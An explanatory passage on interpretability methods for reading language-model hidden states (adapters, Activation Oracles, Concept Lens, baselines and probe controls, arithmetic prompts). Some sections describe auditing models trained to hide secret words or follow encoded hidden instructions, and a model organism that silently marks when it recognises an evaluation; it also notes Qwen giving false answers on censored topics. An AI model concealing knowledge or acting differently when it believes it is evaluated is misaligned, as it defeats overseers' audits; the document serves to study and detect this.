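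Ordinary hidden states are harder to read because they mix many kinds of information. On two-step questions such as the one about *The Republic*, the small Wikipedia adapter found the unstated bridge entity for 91.0% of 500 questions, compared with 56.4% without training. But the researchers generated 6,400 descriptions per question, across layers, tokens and repeated samples, and counted a question as solved if any description named the entity. Among questions that both methods solved, the name appeared in 4.3% of the trained reader's descriptions and 0.4% of the untrained reader's. An auditor who didn't know the answer was Plato would have had to pick his name out when about 96% of the trained reader's descriptions didn't mention it.

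### Does the bias act as part of the prompt?

The vector $b$ brings about 85% of the improvement, measured by how well the reader predicts the tokens of the correct label. On Llama Scope features the loss, which is lower for better predictions, was 4.834 with the unchanged vector, 4.543 with $\alpha$ alone, 1.787 with $\alpha$ and $b$, and 1.619 with the best adapter. The share due to $b$ is therefore

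$$\frac{4.543 - 1.787}{4.834 - 1.619} \approx 0.86.$$

Part of this improvement comes only from matching the style of the training labels, which are short phrases that end with a quotation mark. A reader that learns to write such phrases lowers its loss even when it gets the content wrong, so the figure doesn't mean that 85% of the correct readings come from $b$.

Still, $b$ closely resembles a one-token soft prompt. It is learned in training, is the same for every state, and enters where a word's embedding would. To isolate its effect, the researchers inserted a zero vector, which leaves only $b$. The Goodfire adapter then produced "The assistant is providing a list of options or alternatives", and the Wikipedia adapter produced "the Russian composer who wrote the opera Eugene Onegin". Neither output describes any state, and both are typical of the training labels.

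They also trained an adapter on labels in capital letters and varied the strength of the state relative to $b$. The share of descriptions in capitals fell from 100% at the lowest strength to 1.4% at the highest. The hit rate peaked at an intermediate strength, where 80% were in capitals. So $b$ seems to carry the format and a default kind of answer, while the state supplies the specific content.

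Alternatively, a hidden state from layer 19 may be outside the range the model can process at the first layer, and $b$ may move it into that range. If $b$ did only this, different layers would probably need different corrections. But a single adapter for all 32 layers had a slightly higher hit rate than 32 separate ones (65.7% versus 64.7%). This favours the soft-prompt explanation but doesn't settle it, because a vector added to the state could both act as a soft prompt and correct the range. Moving $b$ to its own token next to the placeholder would help separate the two effects.

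When a state is weak or unlike the training data, the Wikipedia adapter may default to naming a specific composer or rock band, and this wrong answer looks the same as a real finding.

### Readers trained to answer questions

The adapter is trained to answer only one question, about meaning. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced LatentQA in 2024 so that researchers could ask other questions. They fine-tuned a copy of the model on states paired with questions and answers, which changed the reader itself. The source prompts were conversations in which the assistant follows an instruction, such as to talk like a pirate. A question might be "What is the assistant's tone?"

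Karvonen and colleagues trained their Activation Oracles on a wider mix of tasks. The inspection prompt of an Activation Oracle has a fixed form. It gives the source layer, then one placeholder for each inserted state, then the question, as in "Layer 18: ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?" The question marks after the layer number are the placeholders. After the reader's second layer, each placeholder's state $h_i$ becomes

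$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i \rVert \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert},$$

where $v_i$ is the state from the studied model. The formula keeps the direction of $v_i$ and gives it the length of $h_i$, so nobody has to tune the insertion strength by hand. Karvonen and colleagues first tried replacing $h_i$ at this layer, but the states at the placeholders grew about 100,000 times longer during training.

The training set contained about a million examples:

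| Task | Examples | What the reader had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to the assistant | 64,000 | Answer questions about tone, persona or constraints |
| Classification | 336,000 | Answer yes or no, for example "Is this statement true?" |
| Neighbouring text | 600,000 | Write the tokens before or after the ones whose states it received |

The last task needs no labels and can use any text. For classification, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote around 20 versions of each question. Roughly half the answers were "yes" and half "no", so the reader could not do well by always giving the same answer. Karvonen and colleagues also varied which token near the end of the text they read. Readers trained on a single position generalised poorly.

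The researchers then tested the readers on models that had learned a secret during fine-tuning. In one test, the studied model gives hints about a word that it must never write. The source prompt contained a demand for the word, which the model declined to give, and the reader was asked, "What is the secret word in this text?" The reader named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier method based on internal states. In another test, on hidden instructions that the studied model receives in encoded form, the figures were 59% and 52%.

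Facts about invented people were harder to read. The reader received states from a prompt with only a name, and the facts existed only in the studied model's weights. Across the open models, accuracy rose from about 5% without training to about 14% with it. The fine-tuned models' own recall of the facts was fragile. They answered over 80% of open questions correctly but were near chance on yes-or-no questions about the same facts.

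Training on a mix of tasks helped. Karvonen and colleagues compared four training sets on twelve combinations of model and test, and the full mix did best on ten. When they kept the number of examples at 400,000, a mix that included neighbouring text still beat one without it on most measures, so the gain did not come only from having more examples.

Fine-tuning the reader is not always better than training an adapter. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* compares adapters and lightly fine-tuned readers trained on the same data. The fine-tuned reader ranked the right topic first for 81.6% of vectors, and the large adapter did so for 82.9%. On Goodfire features, the fine-tuned reader had a hit rate of 62.3%, and the small adapter had 59.2%. The advantage of fine-tuning is probably that the reader can answer a wider range of questions.

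### Oracle Lens

An Activation Oracle turns a state into text. To test the text, a researcher would also like to turn a phrase such as "black hole" into a vector that she can add to the model's states or remove from them. Gurnee and colleagues, who introduced the J-lens, proposed Oracle Lens for this in July 2026. According to Gong and colleagues, it trains auxiliary models to generate phrases from states and to reconstruct vectors from phrases. Template Lens, from the same work, doesn't need to generate phrases but requires a list of concepts in advance.

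Gong and colleagues wanted both directions with much less preparation for each new model. Their Concept Lens uses two fixed prompts in place of trained readers:

1. A token lens, such as the J-lens, gives likely first tokens, such as "black".
2. The first prompt contains the source text and says that the model reading it "will think a concept". The model completes the phrase from each first token, which gives a list of candidates.
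3. The second prompt tells the model to keep one candidate in mind and continues with an unrelated sentence, "The capital of France is Paris." The states at that sentence, minus their usual values, become the candidate's vector.
4. The method ranks the candidates by how well their vectors agree with the original state.

The model has the source text in the second step, so it could guess "black hole" without using the state. The guess still has to match the state in the last step.

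Across five models, the right concept reached the top ten for 36.6% of source prompts with the J-lens, 54.5% with the R-lens (another token lens), and 21.7% with Template Lens. Gong and colleagues' comparison with Oracle Lens is about the preparation required, and these accuracy figures don't show whether Oracle Lens's extra training gives better readings.

Concept Lens is much better at ranking the right concept highly than at including it in its list of candidates. When the right concept was added to the list, it reached the top ten for 80.2% to 98.8% of prompts, depending on the model and the lens. Without this help, the range was 23.1% to 61.9%.

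### The choices that training leaves open

A trained reader still needs someone to write its questions. Karvonen and colleagues asked "Can you describe what is happening in this text?" for an open-ended audit and used "Answer with 'Male' or 'Female' only" when they knew the possible answers. For the encoded instructions, the reader answered in conversational sentences, as it was trained to, but the scoring required a short phrase, so GPT-4.1 extracted one from each answer.

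The choice of states matters as much for a trained reader as for an untrained one. Giving the reader the states of all source tokens worked best on most tests, but a single token did better on the secret-word test. Switching to a single token there raised the accuracy of a reader trained only on the LatentQA data from 4.4% to 21.6%. The best layer also differs between models. With Qwen3.6-27B, *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* reports 6% accuracy on secret words for states from the middle of the model and 41% for states from three quarters of the way up. As with untrained readers, an auditor looking for an unknown secret has no known answer to use in tuning these choices.

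A program could also search over the wording by having a language model write many inspection prompts, testing each on states whose content is known, and keeping the best. It could score the prompts with the same loss that trains an adapter. Unlike a soft prompt, the chosen prompt would be ordinary text that people can check. The work on adapters and Activation Oracles did not include such a search. The adapters used one fixed question, and Karvonen and colleagues chose between two handwritten ones.

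Any such search can select a prompt that was merely lucky. Even if fifty prompts are equally good, one will look better than the rest on a noisy test. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* handles the same problem when it picks the best of six feature descriptions. It selects a description with one round of scoring, scores the winner again with fresh random samples, and reports only the second score. For inspection prompts, the second round should also use new states, since a prompt may happen to suit the states used to choose it.

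### The order of the options

When a question offers two answers, a reader can favour one because it comes first. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) corrected for this in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, when they tested whether a reader can tell that a model has recognised an evaluation. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the sign "§" in its answer whenever it recognises an evaluation, and not to mention the evaluation in its written reasoning. They then used the presence or absence of the sign to label each response.

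They took states from before the sign appeared and asked an Activation Oracle, "Does the model believe it is in evaluation or in deployment?" They also asked with the options in the opposite order. For each order they measured the logit difference between the two answers, and then they took the mean:

$$s = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mathrm{LD}_{\text{evaluation first}} + \mathrm{LD}_{\text{deployment first}}\right), \qquad \mathrm{LD} = \mathrm{logit}(\text{evaluation}) - \mathrm{logit}(\text{deployment}).$$

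Suppose, for illustration, that the state favours "evaluation" by 0.5 and that the first option always gets a bonus of 1.5. The difference is then 2.0 with "evaluation" first and −1.0 with "deployment" first. Either order alone would mislead, but averaging the two cancels the bonus and gives 0.5. This works only if the bonus is the same size in both orders.

Even with this correction, neither the reader nor the probes and lenses in the same comparison could recover the label reliably. Besides the wording, one possible reason is that the reader had learned from states of the original model, before the training with the sign. The label is also narrower than its name suggests. With a system prompt that reminded the model of its trained identity, the sign appeared in 99.7% of answers to MMLU, a set of exam questions, but never on AgentHarm, a test of harmful tasks. A question about "evaluation"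 may therefore not match what the model had recognised, which seems closer to "this is an exam question".

### How confident a trained reader is

Karvonen and colleagues warn that their readers often answer when they have little to go on. The obvious remedy is to ask the reader how sure it is, but *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* shows that this does not work. The researchers tested four readers on 20 secret words and compared several ways to attach a confidence to each answer:

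- The reader writes a number from 0 to 100.
- The researcher samples twenty answers and takes the share of the most common one.
- The researcher computes the probability of each of the 20 words as the answer and picks the highest. This is called forced choice.

The table gives the accuracy of free answers and of forced choice, then the AUC of each confidence measure. AUC here is the chance that a correct answer gets a higher confidence than an incorrect one.

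| Reader | Accuracy, free answer | Accuracy, forced choice | AUC, written number | AUC, agreement | AUC, forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 59% | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 55% | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

The number a model writes for its confidence is not a useful measure of confidence. Gemma-2-9B wrote "100" almost every time. For a model hiding the word "blue", Qwen3.6-27B wrote 100% for both a correct answer and an incorrect one, while agreement gave 75% for the correct answer and 10% for the incorrect one.

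The problem lies more in how the reply is read than in the question about confidence. When the researchers kept the question but offered five labels from "very low" to "very high", the reader's most likely label was still nearly always "very high". But the probability the reader assigned to that label was informative, with an AUC between 0.64 and 0.81.

Forced choice also changes the answers themselves. Nearly all incorrect free answers named none of the 20 words. The readers wrote "secret", "password", "yes" or nothing, often copying a word from the question. On these same samples, readers given a forced choice picked the right word in a third to a half of cases, compared with one in twenty by guessing. As with Concept Lens, the reader can recognise a concept it does not produce unprompted.

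However, the list always contained the secret word, and forced choice can't return an answer that isn't on the list. Without a list, agreement between repeated answers is the best choice. At the standard sampling temperature, agreement differed from the true accuracy by 6 to 18 percentage points on average, and tuning the temperature on just five known secret words reduced the gap. Agreement only measures consistency, so a reader that gives the same wrong answer twenty times still gets the highest score.

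### Concepts that a trained reader leaves out

*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* shows that training a reader on the model being audited can backfire. The researchers fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to each hide one of five words, such as "leaf" or "moon". They then trained a separate reader on each copy's states, and one more on the original model's states.

For models that give hints and were fine-tuned only on the word game, the reader trained on the original model named the hidden word in 94% of cases. Readers trained on a model with a different secret named it in 71% of cases, and readers trained on a model with the same secret in only 35%. Counting closely associated words as correct raised the last figure to 51%, still far below the 99% for the reader trained on the original model.

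When the reader's answer omitted the hidden word, probes could still find it in the reader's internal states. The failure came from changes that training had made to the reader's later layers. One plausible reason is that the states of a model hiding "leaf" carry a trace of "leaf" in every training example, while the correct answers are about tone, sentiment or neighbouring text. A reader trained on such data does best if it ignores the trace.

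Rewording the question may not help with a blind spot of this kind, and an answer that omits a concept is poor evidence that the concept is absent. A second reader, trained on the original model, would have exposed the problem here. The source prompt can also help. For models trained to give hints, the original reader named the word in 93% of cases when the model was giving a hint about it. Models trained to refuse were harder to read, and the source prompts that worked best for them made the model give a hint or think about the word.

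## Checking that the answer comes from the hidden state

A reader that receives the state from "Spain" and writes "Madrid" is right, but its answer may depend little on the state. The words "The largest city in" may lead the reader to name a famous city whatever state the researcher inserts. The state may contain only what is in the source text, which the researcher already has, and the reader may supply the rest. Or the scoring may allow so many guesses that one was likely to be right.

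| Rival explanation | Control |
|---|---|
| The inspection prompt suggests the answer | Run the prompt without the state (unpatched baseline) |
| The state only preserves the source text | Give a model the text and no state (text-only baseline), or reconstruct the text from the state |
| The reader knows the answer | Use facts that only the studied model has learned |
| The method had many guesses | Fix the layers in advance, or give a model without the state as many guesses |

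### Leaving the state out

The researcher gets an unpatched baseline by running the inspection prompt with the placeholder untouched and scoring the output against the same answers. Chen and colleagues use a relevancy score to compare the patched and unpatched runs at every generated token.

An untouched "x" isn't quite neutral, though. The model may treat it as a letter or a variable, and the output is then weak evidence of what the prompt would elicit with a meaningful vector there. A stricter check inserts the hidden state from another item. If the reader still writes "Madrid" when it receives the state from "Peru", the answer comes from the prompt.

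Trained readers need this control too, because fine-tuning changes what they write when they receive no hidden states. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, tested Karvonen and colleagues' readers for Qwen3 models on subjects such as the events at Tiananmen Square in 1989. Qwen has information about these events but gives false answers or refuses to discuss them. The reader revealed the facts more readily when it received no hidden states, so revealing them is not enough to show that it read them from the states. Its fine-tuning had apparently weakened the censorship it inherited from Qwen. An ordinary copy of Qwen given only the transcript also did about as well as the reader on most prompts.

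### Answering from the text alone

Li and colleagues ran a text-only baseline on six relations from the original attribute experiments. They gave an ordinary Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the source text followed by the inspection prompt. They compared this baseline with two readers built from the same model, averaging the readers' results over source layers 1 to 15. The trained reader received the states of all source tokens and gave one answer. Untrained patching used the state of one token and made one attempt at each insertion layer.

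| Relation | Text only | Trained reader | Untrained patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country's currency | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.31 |
| Food's country | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| Athlete's position | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Athlete's sport | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| Product's company | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Star's constellation | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.38 |

With Ministral-8B in place of Llama, the averages were 0.68 for text only, 0.61 for the trained reader and 0.27 for patching.

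The trained Llama reader did significantly better than the baseline on the two athlete relations, but this may only be because it was trained on short answers. An answer counted only if it appeared within 20 tokens, and chat models often take longer than that to answer.

The trained reader never saw the source text, so it must have got at least the subject from the states. The tie at 0.64 means that getting the subject was enough, because any copy of the model could supply the rest. These relations can test whether the states preserve the input, but a high score on them is no evidence that the reader found something the studied model had added.

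### Reconstructing the source text

This explanation requires that the states preserve the text well enough to answer from. Li and colleagues tested that directly:

1. They trained a model to write out a text from its layer-15 states, using 8.8 million passages from MS MARCO, a collection of web text.
2. They used it to reconstruct the source texts of the attribute tests, which it had not seen in training.
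3. They gave each reconstruction and the inspection prompt to an ordinary Llama, which had no access to the states.

Reconstructions from the hidden states of all tokens were almost perfect. They scored 95 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of how many word sequences two texts share. Llama's answers from these reconstructions were right 64% of the time on average, the same as with the original text.

A single state preserves much less. The best reconstructions scored only 13, and they tended to keep the sentence structure but change the names, as when "After moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" became "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005". Even so, answers based on them were right about 30% of the time. Patching from the same source layer into one insertion layer averaged about 10%, and it did worse than reconstruction on five of the six relations.

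Reconstructing the text from the hidden state shows that a reader could answer by recovering the text, but not that it does. To find out whether an answer draws on the studied model's knowledge or the reader's, the researcher needs a studied model and a reader that have learned different facts.

### Facts that only the studied model has learned

To check that the answer comes from the hidden state, Li and colleagues built PersonaQA, a set of 72 made-up people who each have a country and a favourite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. They fine-tuned the studied model on 250 biographies and 250 interviews per person, then ran it on "My name is" followed by the person's name. The inspection prompts were phrases such as "The country of origin for x". The readers had no training on these people.

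There were three versions, and the table gives the average accuracy over the six attributes.

| Version | What the studied model learned, for example | Text only | Untrained patching | Trained reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Mohammad Aziz is from Pakistan and likes cricket | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Shuffled | Mohammad Aziz is from France and likes skiing | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Fantasy | Gravos Brixuna is from Veloria and likes Zephyrball | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

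The trained reader named the right country for 72% of the people in the plausible version. In the shuffled version, it named the country that the studied model had learned in only 3% of cases. When Li and colleagues scored the same kind of output against the original, stereotypical countries, it was right in 94% of cases. The reader had recovered each person's name and guessed the country from it, so the 72% score is not evidence that it read the studied model's knowledge.

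The zeros in the fantasy version are harder to interpret. The studied model had learned the facts, since it could complete sentences about them with 50% to 92% accuracy, depending on the attribute. But facts stored in a model's weights need not appear in its hidden state at a person's name. For example, the model doesn't need to retrieve Gravos Brixuna's favourite sport to process "My name is Gravos Brixuna".

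In an extended version with 200 people and at most ten possible answers per attribute, a linear probe trained on the hidden states predicted the attributes of people outside its training set with 18% to 38% accuracy. Guessing among ten equally common answers would be right 10% of the time. So the states probably held some of this information, though not much of it in a form that a linear probe could use.

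Li and colleagues also reversed the gap in knowledge by training the reader on facts from the fantasy world. They then had it read one model that had learned those facts and one that had not. A faithful reader should score close to zero on the second model. Averaged over the attributes, untrained patching into this reader scored 0.35 when the studied model knew the facts and 0.37 when it didn't. After additional training to answer questions about hidden states, the reader scored 0.24 and 0.27. The reader had learned the short list of possible answers, so part of each score may come from guessing, but whether the studied model knew the facts made no visible difference to the scores.

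### How many guesses the scoring allows

If each try has probability $p$ of producing the right answer by luck, and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of $k$ tries succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

With $p = 0.01$ and 32 insertion layers, this is 28%. On the shuffled version of PersonaQA, a model given the same number of tries but no hidden state scored fairly close to patching on board games, as mentioned earlier, and on sports (19% versus 24%). On food and drink, which have many more possible answers, neither method scored above 1%.

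The same rule partly explains the difference between 0.38 for patching on the six relations and 0.10 for a single pair of layers. The comparison isn't exact, because the 0.38 figure also averages over 15 source layers. A researcher can avoid the problem by using items with known answers to choose the layers, then scoring one output per new item.

The average of 0.38 rose to 0.49 when Li and colleagues stopped doing the runs in parallel. They attribute this to non-determinism, meaning the same computation can give slightly different results each time. But accuracy rose on all six relations, which looks more like a systematic difference between the two set-ups than random noise.

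The average remained below the text-only baseline of 0.64. On the athlete's sport, though, patching rose from 0.73, just below that task's baseline, to 0.86, well above it. A researcher who ran the evaluation only once could have reported either result.

### The same words with different states

Jakkli and colleagues use "text inversion" to mean that a reader works out its answer from recovered text. Activation Oracles should be especially good at this, since Karvonen and colleagues trained them to write the text before or after a token. One way to rule out text inversion is to hold the nearby words fixed and change what the model read earlier.

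Jakkli and colleagues did this with maths problems. One version of a problem gave a swimming pool's length and width, and the other gave only its floor area, which left the problem incomplete. They took 54 fragments that fit both versions, such as "That means we only need to", from the model's reasoning on 25 such pairs. The reader received the hidden states of a fragment and had to judge whether information was missing. It gave the same verdict for both versions of 53 of the 54 fragments, and never correctly identified the missing information.

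This is good evidence that the reader relied on the words, but it doesn't show whether the states at those fragments differed in a way that any method could have read. If a probe had distinguished the two versions from those states, that would have shown that the difference was readable and the reader had failed to read it.

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) argue in *Building Better Activation Oracles* that some tests of this kind are unfair to the reader. Karvonen, who led the original work, is a co-author. In one test, the reader had to explain why Qwen3-8B was about to abandon a line of reasoning. Its answers averaged 1.26 out of 5 for correctness when it received only the last token's state, and 2.10 when it received the states of the last 50 tokens. With 50, it outscored an ordinary Qwen3-8B that was given the full text. A text-only baseline with the full text is therefore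 a poor comparison for a reader given only one token's state.

They also found that these readers tend to answer "No" to yes-or-no questions regardless of the hidden state. On a test of whether a model was telling the user what the user wanted to hear, accuracy was 0.50, but the AUC computed from the scores for "Yes" and "No" was 0.83. They suggest that this bias largely explains the near-chance results that Jakkli and colleagues reported. It can't explain all of them, because Jakkli and colleagues also measured AUC and got only 0.60 on their own version of the task.

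To create new training questions, Bauer and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a model's written reasoning in two and ask about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from the model's hidden states for that part. This rule is also useful for writing inspection prompts, although a reader that is a copy of the studied model might still answer by recovering the text of the first part and predicting how it continues.

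### What decoding is supposed to show

Ghandeharioun and colleagues originally claimed only that moving a state into a new prompt cuts it off from the source text, so nothing more from that text can enter. They acknowledged that the reader can add information of its own. A correct answer therefore shows that the information can be decoded from the state with the help of the reader's remaining layers.

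Li and colleagues' results are compatible with this claim, but they count against the stronger claim that the reader's answer reveals what the studied model knows or has worked out. The weaker claim is enough for some research. If a reader describes Wales from an early layer and Diana from a later one, the reader's own knowledge alone can't explain the change, because it is the same both times. But the weaker claim is not enough for an auditor who wants to know whether a model holds a secret.

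There is also evidence for the stronger claim. The readers that Karvonen and colleagues trained had never received states from a fine-tuned model, yet they recovered some of the facts about invented people. Accuracy was low, but the readers could hardly have learned these facts beforehand.

In another test, Jakkli and colleagues added a vector for the concept of pirates to a model's hidden states. At low strength, the vector hardly changed the model's text, and a language model that read the text did not detect the shift. The Activation Oracle did, which nearby text can't explain. However, the test covered only one concept, and the researchers had inserted it artificially.

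### Control tasks for probes

An untrained probe contains no information about Spain or Madrid, but training can add some. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes a way to measure this. Its main example is part-of-speech tagging, in which the probe uses the hidden state at a word to predict whether the word is a noun, a verb or something else.

1. The researcher gives every distinct word a random tag. "Walk" may become an adjective, and it stays one wherever it occurs.
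2. She relabels the whole corpus with these tags and trains a probe of the same kind on it.

The random tags have nothing to do with grammar, so the probe can learn them only by memorising words. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

Suppose one probe gets 97% on real tags and 92% on random ones, and another gets 96% and 70%. The second is far more selective, so its 96% is better evidence about what the hidden states encode. Hewitt and Liang found that simple linear probes were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy.

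*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) later objected that the control task's random tags remove ambiguity. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in English but gets only one tag in the control task, so pure memorisation is the best strategy and the task doesn't resemble language.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested the assumption that control accuracy depends only on the probe. Control accuracy dropped substantially when a model with random weights replaced the trained language model. It therefore also depends on the hidden states, probably because some states make it easier to tell which word they belong to.

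*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) describes a successor to control tasks that measures how compactly one could transmit the labels to someone who already has the states. The message is longer if the probe has to memorise the labels, and the researcher doesn't have to tune the probe for selectivity. Control tasks are still in use, for example in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025). Li and colleagues liken their shuffled version of PersonaQA to a control task because it also breaks the link between a name and its plausible attributes.

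Control tasks are informative only if the same words occur in training and testing, because no probe can predict the random tag of a word it has never seen. A researcher who tests a probe only on countries outside its training set has already excluded simple memorisation.

### Checking a claim about Plato

The adapter experiment on two-step questions includes a sentence about the birthplace of the author of "Republic", which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct completes with "Athens". One claim to check is that the model represents Plato at the word "Republic" when it does this. Suppose a reader with the small Wikipedia adapter describes a hidden state from this word and names Plato.

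The researcher first runs the unpatched baseline. With a zero vector, this adapter led to a description of a Russian composer, so the prompt does not produce Plato by default. She also inserts states from other questions, such as one about the author of *Don Quixote*, and counts how often "Plato" appears.

She needs this rate because of the number of guesses. The experiment in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* produced 6,400 descriptions per question. A reader that wrote "Plato" once in 2,000 descriptions, whatever the state, would name him at least once with probability

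$$1-\left(1-\tfrac{1}{2000}\right)^{6400} \approx 0.96.$$

So she uses other questions to choose one layer, then reports how many descriptions name Plato when they are generated from the hidden state at that layer and the last token of the title.

The text-only baseline is a problem for the claim. The researchers kept only questions for which the model could name the intermediate entity when asked, so a copy of the model that is given the title can answer "Plato". Although the prompt doesn't mention Plato, the hidden state may hold only the title, and the reader may infer the author from it.

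Reconstruction can help if she does it layer by layer. The adapter inserts every state at the embedding layer, so the reader has the same number of layers to process it, whichever layer it came from. Suppose she can recover the title equally well from layers 5 and 15, both with a reconstruction model and with the adapter, but the descriptions name Plato only for layer 15. It would then be a poor explanation that the reader inferred Plato from the title, because that inference should work equally well for both layers.

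To tell whether an answer comes from the studied model's hidden state or the reader model's own knowledge, a researcher can fine-tune a copy of the studied model, but not the reader, on texts that say Aristotle wrote *The Republic*. She continues until the copy gives Stagira, Aristotle's birthplace, as the birthplace of the book's author. If the reader then names Aristotle as the author when given the copy's hidden state, it got the answer from that state, whereas "Plato" would suggest that it used its own knowledge. Li and colleagues recommend this kind of test, using inputs that the two models answer differently.

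A linear probe can't reason from a book to its author as a language model can. In the adapter experiment, the researchers trained probes to map hidden states to an embedding model's vectors for the entities. At its best layer, the probe found the intermediate entity for 67.0% of questions, compared with 73.0% for the adapter. This supports the claim that the states contain the entity, but the probe may have learned to associate books with their authors. A researcher can train a second probe on random pairings to measure how much a probe can memorise, and test the original probe on books and authors it has never seen.

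If the claim passes all these checks, the state contains information about Plato that the reader did not supply. To find out whether the original model uses that information, she replaces Plato's direction in the model's state with Aristotle's and checks whether the output changes from "Athens" to "Stagira".

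## Prompts for arithmetic

Sums make convenient source prompts because their correct answers are known and a researcher can generate thousands that differ in a single number. Unlike with "Spain", she must also choose whether to write the sum in symbols or words, whether to put examples or an instruction before it, and whether to read the state at one of the numbers, at the operator or at the "=" sign. The information she can find at each of these tokens depends on how the model's tokenizer splits numbers.

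### How tokenizers split numbers

Llama-3-8B has a single token for every whole number up to 999, so it receives "36+59=" as four tokens and can answer with one. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, report that whole numbers from 0 to 361 are single tokens in GPT-J, as are those from 0 to 557 in Pythia-6.9B. Gemma-2-9B has a separate token for each digit.

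When each number is a single token, the state at "59" covers the whole number, and the model predicts the whole answer at "=", where the researcher can compare the logit of "95" with that of any other candidate. If the model instead writes the answer as "9" and then "5", it only has to predict the "9" at "=". It may compute the "5" one token later, so a researcher may not find 95 in the state at "=" even if the model adds correctly.

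In *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023) had this problem with LLaMA 7B, which also splits numbers into digits, so they kept only questions with single-digit results for that model. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) similarly uses only single-token numbers. It leaves GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-7B out of its arithmetic experiments because their tokenizers split most two- and three-digit numbers.

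Most of the evidence concerns small numbers in models that have a token for each of them. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) warn that studying models with single-digit tokens might lead to different conclusions, because the methods people learn at school depend on separating the digits. Models may also represent some single-token numbers differently from others. Kantamneni and Tegmark found a sharp break in GPT-J's representations at 100, and studied addition only for numbers from 0 to 99.

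### Four ways to write a sum

The table below shows 36+59 in each study's format. The fourth study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), examined Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku.

| Study | Source prompt | Help for the model | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolfo and colleagues | "Q: How much is 36 plus 59? A:" and five other templates | Two worked examples | 1 to 300 |
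| Nikankin and colleagues | "36 + 59 =" | None | 0 to 1,000 in Llama3-8B |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | "Output ONLY a number. 36+59=" | An instruction | 0 to 99 |
| Lindsey and colleagues | "calc: 36+59=" | The label "calc:" | 0 to 99 |

Worked examples and instructions help weaker models answer correctly. Kantamneni and Tegmark first prompted with the sum alone, then got significantly better results by adding an instruction. With the instruction, GPT-J answered 80.5% of the sums correctly. Llama3.1-8B answered 98.0% correctly with a different opening, "The following is a correct addition problem." Kantamneni and Tegmark say they did not search exhaustively for these wordings.

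Nikankin and colleagues left out worked examples because, when a prompt begins with two solved sums, the model may use some of its components to infer the pattern from them. A search for the components that matter would then find those too. They used only sums that the model answered correctly without examples.

Stolfo and colleagues looked for where the numbers and the result appear in the model. They patched the output of one attention or MLP layer at a time between paired questions and measured how the probabilities of the two results changed. In GPT-J, the first MLP mattered at the two numbers, while attention in layers 11 to 18 and the MLPs around layer 20 mattered at the last token.

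Any of these layers could matter because it carries the numbers or because it carries the result. Prompt pairs with different numbers but the same result, such as 25+7 and 14+18, help separate the two. With these pairs, the later MLP layers at the last token accounted for only 4.4% of the total MLP effect, down from 40.2%, so they seem to carry the result. The attention layers mattered with both kinds of pairs, which suggests that they bring the numbers to the last token.

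They also wrote the numbers as words. At layer 19, half of the 400 most influential neurons for numerals were also among the top 400 for words, compared with about 10% expected by chance. For questions that only required GPT-J to repeat a number from the text, the overlap was 22% or 23%. So GPT-J uses much of the same computation for numerals and words, at least for numbers up to twenty, the only ones whose names are single tokens.

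The short prompt of Nikankin and colleagues always has "=" as its fourth token, so they could easily plot the activity of single neurons there against both numbers. One neuron in Llama3-8B was active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180. Others responded to patterns such as an even first number. In the later layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to get most sums right. They call this a "bag of heuristics", since each neuron slightly raises the score of some answers and the right answer ends up with the highest total. They also trained linear probes at every token, which could decode the answer with high accuracy only at "=", from layer 16 of 32 onwards.

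Kantamneni and Tegmark looked at how the model represents each number before it adds them. They modelled the state at a number $a$ as $h_a = C\,B(a)^{\top}$, where $C$ is a fitted matrix and

$$B(a) = \left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \ldots\right] \quad \text{for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100.$$

The first entry places the number on a line by size, and each cosine and sine pair places it on a circle, which together make a helix. On the circle with $T = 10$, for example, 59 is at the same point as 9 and 49 because they share a last digit.

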